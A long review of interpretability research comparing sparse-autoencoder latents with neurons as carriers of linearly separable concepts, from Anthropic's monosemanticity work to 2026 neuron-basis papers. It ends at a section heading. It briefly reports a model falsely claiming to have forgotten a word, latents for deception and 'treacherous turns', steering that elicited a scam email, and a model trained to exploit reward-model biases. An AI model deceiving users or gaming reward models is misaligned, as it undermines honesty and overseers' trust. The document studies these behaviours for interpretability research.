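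In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic describe a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. The team first tried to prevent the mixing by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A toy case shows why. A model has a single neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must spread its probability evenly over three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,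 or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The team then left the model unchanged and used an SAE to decompose its activations.

### The model and the dictionary

The model has one layer with 512 ReLU neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the neurons' activations for 8 billion tokens, and did most of their analysis on an SAE with 4,096 latents.

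In a one-layer model, it is easy to see what a latent does because the scores for the next token are almost a linear function of the latents' activations. The team acknowledges that using a single layer also makes linear features more likely than they would be in a deeper model. They chose an SAE, whose encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, over stronger methods of sparse coding because those might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

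### A stand-in for the concept

To check a latent against a concept, one needs to know which tokens have the concept. Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a short program can recognise. For Arabic script, they gave each piece of text $s$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which compares how common $s$ is in Arabic script with how common it is in the training data as a whole. A full stop that was equally common in both would score 0. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so a token found nowhere else is 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as common there as overall, and its score is about 6.6.

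The latent fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use Arabic script. Of the tokens that activate it, 81 per cent are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the script's share of the data. The team calls this property specificity, which corresponds to precision. The share of tokens in Arabic script is only 25 per cent among the weakest activations but 98 per cent among activations above 5.

Sensitivity (recall) is lower. In a random sample, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent fired on each. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main latent fires on the second token and another latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the score was 0.74. For a rare concept and a detector that is either on or off, the correlation is close to the square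 root of precision times recall, so 0.74 would imply a recall of roughly 0.68. This estimate is rough because the real correlation also depends on how strongly the latent fires.

Three other latents went through the same test. The stand-in was sometimes worse than the latent:

| Latent | Correlation with its score | Main reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The score rejects sequences containing spaces or punctuation |
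| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover "al-" and the first part of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Probably another latent that fires on the first part of split characters |
| Base64 (binary data written as text) | 0.38 | The score accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have a latent of their own |

The model also uses the Arabic latent's direction. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When the team gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and fixed the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued with text that fit the latent's label. An SAE for a second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

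### Why no neuron matched

Bricken and colleagues looked for a matching neuron in three ways. They read the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron, and found Arabic script in only one passage, for one neuron. They examined the latent's decoder direction, in which 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude and the three largest are negative. They also searched for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The model loses little by sharing a neuron among languages, because a text is rarely in two of them at once. Someone studying the neurons one by one would have missed the Arabic feature.

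This is good evidence that an SAE can find a separating direction that no single neuron provides. It is weaker evidence about high-level concepts, because a token's script is mostly visible from the token itself and the team says it picked these latents because they were easy to analyse. A concept such as fantasy games would have been much harder to score.

The result also concerns the neurons' activations after the ReLU. A threshold on the latent is a flat boundary in the 512-dimensional space of those activations. In the residual stream that the MLP reads, the same boundary usually has corners, because each neuron switches on at a different place. The MLP may therefore have done some of the separating.

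### Ratings of latents and neurons

To see whether the chosen latents were typical, co-author Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and whether it fitted both the passages and the unit's effect on the next token. Bricken and colleagues drew the passages evenly from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one reads only the passages that activate them most. Jermyn rated 412 slices of the activation range from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

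The team then had Anthropic's model Claude describe each unit and predict its activations on 60 new snippets of nine tokens each. The predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the description to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

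The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to be a quirk of the rubric, though the human ratings come from one rater, who had a stake in the result. The team left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired. Like other scores that start from the unit, these ratings also provide little information about the cases the unit misses.

To test whether the SAE had merely found patterns in the text, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the scrambled model. This second SAE had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, and the team could find no sensible interpretation for them. In the real model, replacing the neurons' activations with the first SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to predicting text.

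### The residual stream of small Pythia models

The hypothesis that one latent can separate a high-level concept is mainly about the residual stream, which Bricken and colleagues did not study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Each SAE's encoder and decoder used the same directions.

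To score a latent, they ran the model on 50,000 lines of web text and gave GPT-4 five of the 64-token fragments on which the latent fired most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a description, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activation on each token of five other fragments that strongly activated it and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as firing on the letter W and words that begin with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was described as firing on actions.

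The team compared 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the axes of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, and ICA looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve. The latents scored much higher than all of these in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly any better than the other directions in the last layer. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores, but the latents stayed ahead, again mostly in the early layers.

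The decline matters more for the hypothesis than the average does, because researchers expect high-level concepts in the middle layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring may partly explain the decline, since people can often best describe a late feature by its effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. The residual stream's axes are also a weak baseline, because they are not neurons and turned out to be no easier to interpret than random directions.

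Other latents resemble the Arabic one. One fires only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes a following "s" less likely, as expected for words like "let's". It does not fire on all apostrophes, and different latents cover those in "we'll" and "don't".

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the latents. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with a name that appeared earlier. They then replaced some latents' values with those from a sentence containing a different name. This moved the predictions towards those for the other sentence, with fewer and smaller changes than PCA directions required. But the reconstructions left a good deal out. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, which is roughly like choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

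When Cunningham and colleagues tried the method on MLP activations, many latents never fired. The two papers therefore support different claims. Bricken and colleagues show that latents are easier to interpret than neurons in one small MLP, while Cunningham and colleagues show that the residual stream contains interpretable directions, most clearly in early layers.

### The case for reading neurons directly

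*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published a broader challenge in October, a long, informal essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

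He retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture, and says that the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one meaning and extend it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

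Cammarata contrasts these figures with the median of 0 that neurons received from Bricken and colleagues. The two measurements are hard to compare, because Bricken and colleagues studied a model with 512 neurons and gave weak activations as much weight as strong ones. Cammarata's figures come from a far larger model and, Cammarata says, depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Judging by strong activations makes latents look better too, as the Arabic latent's rise from 25 to 98 per cent shows.

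The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

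AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is an easy test because random text seldom includes similar passages where the neuron doesn't fire, which would show that a description is too broad. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

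In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted that vector with the J-lens, a linear map from a layer's activations to concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians (tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly) over many token positions, and that very noisy positions can corrupt the average. Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

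One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in texts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The word makes sense in both, although the texts have nothing else in common. If the neuron were used to detect texts about password cracking, it would wrongly flag those about the Gospel. The 1 per cent figure therefore largely fails to answer the original complaint that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It shows that the complaint may matter less to somebody who wants to know how the neuron affects the output.

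| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Whether a person could explain activations of all strengths | Median of 0 for neurons, 12 for latents |
| Cammarata | How many jobs each pole has, mainly in strong activations | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | How many patterns of causes and effects a neuron has | Most have one, or one that dominates |
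| Shone and Dunlap | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

### Replies

The published replies mostly question how clean neurons are, without arguing that latents are better. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* relays reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's figures, since one can label many neurons without knowing how they work together. Cammarata says it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

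*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which appeared in late November, gives a more specific reply. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token when the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction in full would therefore require reading more neurons in the larger model, however clear each one was.

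inneratom-ai also points out that an expert's neurons only see the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The model that Goodfire studied has not had this check, and its router depends less on which token it receives. Nor has inneratom-ai yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

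In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the neuron descriptions tested on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on these unusual inputs, where a safety researcher would most need them.

### What readable neurons would mean for linear directions

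If the case for neurons is correct, it weakens the argument that researchers need an SAE to interpret a model, but it would not be evidence against linear directions. A neuron's axis is a direction in the space of MLP activations, and the fixed vector that the neuron adds is a direction in the residual stream. When a neuron that responds to a single concept fires, it adds a representation of that concept along this vector. A layer of such neurons would fit the sparse-sum claim rather well, with the neurons' output vectors as the dictionary.

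Whether a readable neuron shows that a concept is linearly separable in the residual stream before the MLP depends on the type of neuron. A ReLU neuron has a flat boundary, as a ReLU latent does, so if one fired on exactly the examples of a concept, the concept would be linearly separable in the neuron's input. Neurons in the Qwen models multiply two numbers, each computed from its own dot product, so the inputs that activate one strongly lie behind a curved boundary. Such a neuron could distinguish a concept perfectly even if the concept were not linearly separable in its input.

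Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several ways that neurons can be polysemantic without it. In the simplest, two features are stored at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features do not interfere and fit in two dimensions. A rotation would align each feature with a single axis, so separating them does not require a dictionary larger than the number of neurons.

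A concept can also have a direction without having a neuron of its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without training anything. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so labels still helped find information the selected neurons missed.

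## Abstract concepts in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Arabic script is convenient to study because a short program can recognise it, but it is hardly an abstract concept, and Bricken and colleagues studied it in a model with only one layer. Eight months later, many of the same researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report latents for landmarks, programming errors and secrecy. Their work is the best-known evidence that SAEs can find high-level concepts in a large model, though they measured only part of what the single-latent claim requires.

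### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained three SAEs of different widths on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three had a ReLU gate and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

| Width | Latents that never fired in 10 million tokens | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
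|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows a pattern called feature splitting. The narrowest SAE has one latent for San Francisco, and the widest has eleven nearby latents for more specific things. Widening an SAE can therefore give narrower concepts their own latents but leave the broader concept without a single latent.

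Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than an MLP has neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. They also suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so an SAE trained on it can capture every part of such a feature except what later layers contribute. They picked the middle layer because earlier research had led them to expect abstract features there, but they did not compare layers to test this expectation.

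### How specific the Golden Gate Bridge latent is

No short program can decide whether a passage is about neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each latent's description matched the text that activated it. They tested four latents, which represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, using about 1,000 activations of each. A grade of 0 meant that the description was irrelevant to the passage, 1 that it was vaguely related, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it identified them cleanly. They chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the four are not a random sample.

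Strong activations almost always matched the descriptions, while weaker ones tended to occur on related things. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent fired strongly on trains, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activated on text in many languages. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary. Since these sentences share almost no tokens, the latent can't just be detecting a string of letters.

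The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Some other latents fired strongly on many images regardless of content, so the team excluded those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge latent ranked first among the rest. That ranking is less impressive than the one for Wikipedia, which needed no such filter, but the transfer from text to images is still hard to explain unless the model represents the two similarly.

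### Weak activations and missed cases

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. The strength of a feature might represent the model's confidence, or the latent might activate weakly on related ideas. The SAE might also have separated the features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong. Interference between overlapping directions would also produce weak activations. These explanations have different implications for the linear hypothesis, and we cannot tell from the grades which of them apply.

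The grades also don't measure how often the latent misses its concept. For example, if 500 tokens in a collection of texts refer to the bridge, the latent might fire strongly on 100 tokens, 98 of which refer to the bridge, and weakly on 900, 270 of which do. It would then miss the other 132 tokens that refer to the bridge.

| Tokens counted as detections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
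| Strong activations only | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| All activations | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Someone who grades the strong activations will find this latent nearly perfect, yet no threshold makes it a good detector.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure sensitivity rigorously, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. A latent may also represent something narrower than its description, so it will seem to miss examples that fall outside what it represents. The Wikipedia sentences are a basic check, but they are all central examples of the concept. A passing reference to "the bridge" in a story set in San Francisco would be a harder case.

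The team considers the weak activations relatively unimportant because setting them to zero can make latents more specific while barely affecting the reconstruction, and because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's output. This is a reasonable argument about what the model uses, but it does not help someone who wants to find every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge.

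### Errors in code, addition and deception

The most thorough test of an abstract latent used code, where it is clear what counts as a mistake. The latent fired on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It could have been responding to Python, to typing errors or to that particular word. But it fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, neither of which involves a misspelling.

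These tests are more informative than a collection of top passages because each could have ruled out a simpler description, but the latent's recall is still unknown. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error, and do not claim that this one covers them all.

Another latent fires on functions that add numbers. When the team defined a function "bar" that called a second function to do the addition, the latent fired on "bar" as well, but not when the second function multiplied instead. The name "bar" is the same in both cases, so the latent has to reflect what the function does. A third latent fires on security flaws in code and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The team found it by fitting a linear classifier to the latents' activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

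The widest and narrowest SAEs contain latents with descriptions such as "secrecy", "biding time" and "treacherous turns". "Deception" here can mean either that a text is about deception or that a model is deceiving the person it is talking to. The passages that most strongly activate these latents are about people who hide their intentions, often in film dialogue. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and they do not measure whether any latent separates a model's lies from its honest answers.

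Scaling Monosemanticity describes one case that comes closer. When a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, the model claimed to have done so, which is impossible because the word remains in the text it is processing. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Raising it to twice its highest observed value led the model to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a latent for honesty had a similar effect. This evidence comes from a single prompt, and a latent for internal conflict probably fires in many conversations in which nobody is lying.

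### Clamping latents

The team tested whether the descriptions predict a latent's effect on the model by "clamping" latents, or holding them at fixed values, while Sonnet produced text. Each value was a multiple of the highest activation they had observed for that latent.

| Latent | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3× | It makes up an error message for correct code |
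| Code error | −5× | It gives the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5× | It states that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Excessive praise | 5× | It praises a user for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10× | It writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| AI assistant | −2× | It claims to be a person |

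The team wrote the descriptions from passages on which the latents fired, then clamped the latents in texts where they were mostly inactive. The effects matched the descriptions, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. The addition result is particularly convincing because the model's explanation of its wrong answer also described the function as returning a sum.

Clamping a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Results at such extreme values don't show what the latents do in ordinary use. Work on misaligned models more directly addresses whether a latent can explain harmful behaviour that arises without clamping.

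Removing latents gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses them. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. As expected, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect when the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team.

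The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on this prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Activation strength is therefore a poor guide to the relative importance of different latents, even if stronger activations of the same latent have more influence. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly reflected the words of the prompt or the coming answer, perhaps because the model did the relevant computation before or after the middle layer.

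### Which concepts get their own latent

The experiments so far start with a latent and test what it represents. Templeton and colleagues also started with concepts and looked for their latents. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically named the concept or part of it.

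Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the widest SAE. They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not, though wider SAEs covered rarer concepts.

The relation is surprisingly regular. If a dictionary has $N$ live latents, a concept has an even chance of getting its own at a frequency slightly below

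$$p \approx \frac{1}{N}.$$

For the narrowest SAE, this means about one mention in a million tokens, and for the widest, about one in 12 million. Dividing by the number of live latents makes the curves for all three SAEs nearly coincide. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65 per cent of latents never fired, as in the widest SAE, the dictionary would need almost three billion in total.

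The loss function gives an SAE little reason to include rare concepts, so a missing latent is weak evidence about whether the concept is linearly separable. Templeton and colleagues note that a reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

Finding a latent is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the test relies on descriptions of latents. A latent described as "Mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted as one for Feynman, although it would make a poor detector of him. The coverage figures therefore measure how often a suitable description exists, which may be more often than a latent separates the concept. It is also unclear whether a concept's rarity in the SAEs' training data or in Sonnet's matters, because the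 two datasets were so similar that a concept rare in one was rare in the other.

The team believes Sonnet may have orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contain. With current methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### Whether concepts are most separable in the middle

Since these SAEs all come from one layer, they cannot show that concepts are easier to separate there than elsewhere. There is a mathematical reason to expect the differences between nearby layers to be modest. Suppose a later activation vector $x'$ is an exact linear function of an earlier one, $x' = Ax + c$, and that $A$ is invertible. Then a boundary that separates a concept in the earlier layer has an exact counterpart in the later one:

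$$w \cdot x + b = w' \cdot x' + b', \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w, \qquad b' = b - w' \cdot c.$$

The concept stays just as separable, although its direction may change completely. Real layers only approximate this. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted such functions between layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. The functions explained a large share of the later layer's variance, but the share fell as the layers got further apart. The unexplained part could still contain what distinguishes a particular concept.

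In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much the directions change. He studied 17 concepts, including sarcasm, certainty and urgency, in 29 models. For each concept, he used about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without. At every layer, he defined the concept's direction as the difference between the two groups' average activation vectors. He scored separation by the distance between the averages relative to the spread within each group.

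Separation had an average of 2.2 peaks per concept in each model, rather than a single peak in the middle. Henry divided the layers into regions around these peaks and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each region. The mean cosine similarity was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Estimates from separate halves of the sentences at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97, so sampling error explains little of the change. This comparison slightly understates the sampling error, because he made it at the peaks, where the directions are easiest to estimate.

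Directions mostly settled late, in the last 15 to 30 per cent of the layers, partly because the method ends each concept's last region at the model's final layer. Henry found that removing the direction just after each region reduced separation at the final layer more than removing it at the peak in 69 per cent of cases. When he compared it with removal at other layers of similar depth, the figure was only 53 per cent, which is close to chance. Depth therefore explains the advantage, since a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept.

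An independent researcher ran this study, using sentences written by language models. For deception, causation and moral value, the sentence pairs often contrasted the concept with its opposite rather than its absence. The study is still evidence against treating the middle layers as the best place for every concept.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the activation vectors from all layers of a model. For a given token, a latent was usually active at just one layer, but that layer varied between tokens. They had expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it.

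They measured this by how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for a typical latent was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance across all the tokens. The spread across tokens tended to be greater in larger models.

This suggests that an SAE trained only on the middle layer may also miss cases because, on some tokens, the concept may match the latent's direction at an earlier or later layer instead. But the concept may still be present when a latent switches off, since the multi-layer SAE uses the same encoder direction for a latent at every layer, and Henry's results suggest that the concept's own direction changes from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first translating each layer's activations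 into a form closer to that of the last layer, but the overall pattern remained.

Some evidence does favour the middle layers as the place to find abstract concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They could read the general idea of reward-model bias from a layer just before the midpoint, but only particular biases from a layer two-thirds of the way through. Earlier work with SAEs had found the same difference. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied a text-to-speech model in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. The share of latents responding to both text and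 speech peaked at 47 per cent in layer 12, about halfway through, and fell to 4 per cent by layer 20.

These examples suggest that the middle layer is a good place to look for concepts that are tied neither to the input's wording nor to the next output. They do not show that high-level concepts in general are most separable there. The best layer seems to depend on the concept and on whether one measures the distance between groups, the stability of the direction or the effect of removing it. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept in the middle layer should check other layers before concluding that the concept has no direction.

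### Open dictionaries and descriptions in words

Outsiders can run such checks on open models but not on Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic has not released. Poduval and colleagues point to Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections of SAEs for many layers of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama models. With these, anyone can test the same concept at different layers and SAE widths.

The SAEs in such collections are usually trained on each layer separately, so many of their latents may represent information that earlier layers already contained. Poduval and colleagues instead trained each SAE on the part of the activation vector that could not be predicted from the previous selected layer. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary SAEs did, 78 to 86 per cent compared with 82 to 90. But at the sparsest setting, they were better at separating labelled concepts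 with a few latents. A classifier using only five latents was right 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 for ordinary SAEs. This advantage nearly vanished at the densest setting.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, do without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a short text about it. The second reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the vector. If $h$ is the vector and $t$ the text, training reduces

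$$\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the second model. The second model learns from the error directly, while the first learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective does not require the text to make sense to people, so the team first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the passages the vectors came from. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so they probably do not depend on a hidden code.

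One can also edit a description and steer the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the description's references from rabbits to mice. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions can name concepts that have no SAE latent, which helps with the rare concepts that SAEs leave out. In the Haiku model with the reward-model biases, an SAE trained on generic text had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder was also trained on generic text, and its descriptions did express that idea. However, it started as a copy of the altered model,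 so it had the advantage of keeping some of what that model had learned.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it writes up to 500 tokens for every vector, whereas an SAE needs only a few matrix operations. Anthropic has also continued to work on SAEs. In its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

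For the linear hypothesis, the most important difference is that the model writing the descriptions processes the activation vector nonlinearly. It may recover information that no flat boundary could separate, and it may add inferences that the vector does not contain. A correct description of a concept is therefore evidence that the vector carries information about the concept, but not that the concept has a direction.

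## First letters of words in Gemma 2: a concept with known labels

Templeton and colleagues could not measure how often their latents missed a concept, because nobody had a full list of the passages that contained it. By contrast, anyone can label every token in a model's vocabulary by its first letter without error, so researchers can calculate recall as well as precision.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The model receives each token as a unit, not as a string of letters, but it can give the first letter with high accuracy regardless of the token's length. A linear probe at layer 12, from Zhang and colleagues (2026), identified the letter correctly for 95.8 per cent of test tokens. First letters are therefore linearly separable for nearly all tokens, and when a latent misses a token that the probe gets right, the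 error comes from the SAE.

"Starts with S" is a fact about spelling, not a high-level concept, so the error rates below may not apply to concepts such as deception, for which there may not even be a good probe. But the same kind of error can arise whenever a broad concept regularly accompanies a narrower one, as "noun" accompanies "dog".

### Letter latents compared with probes

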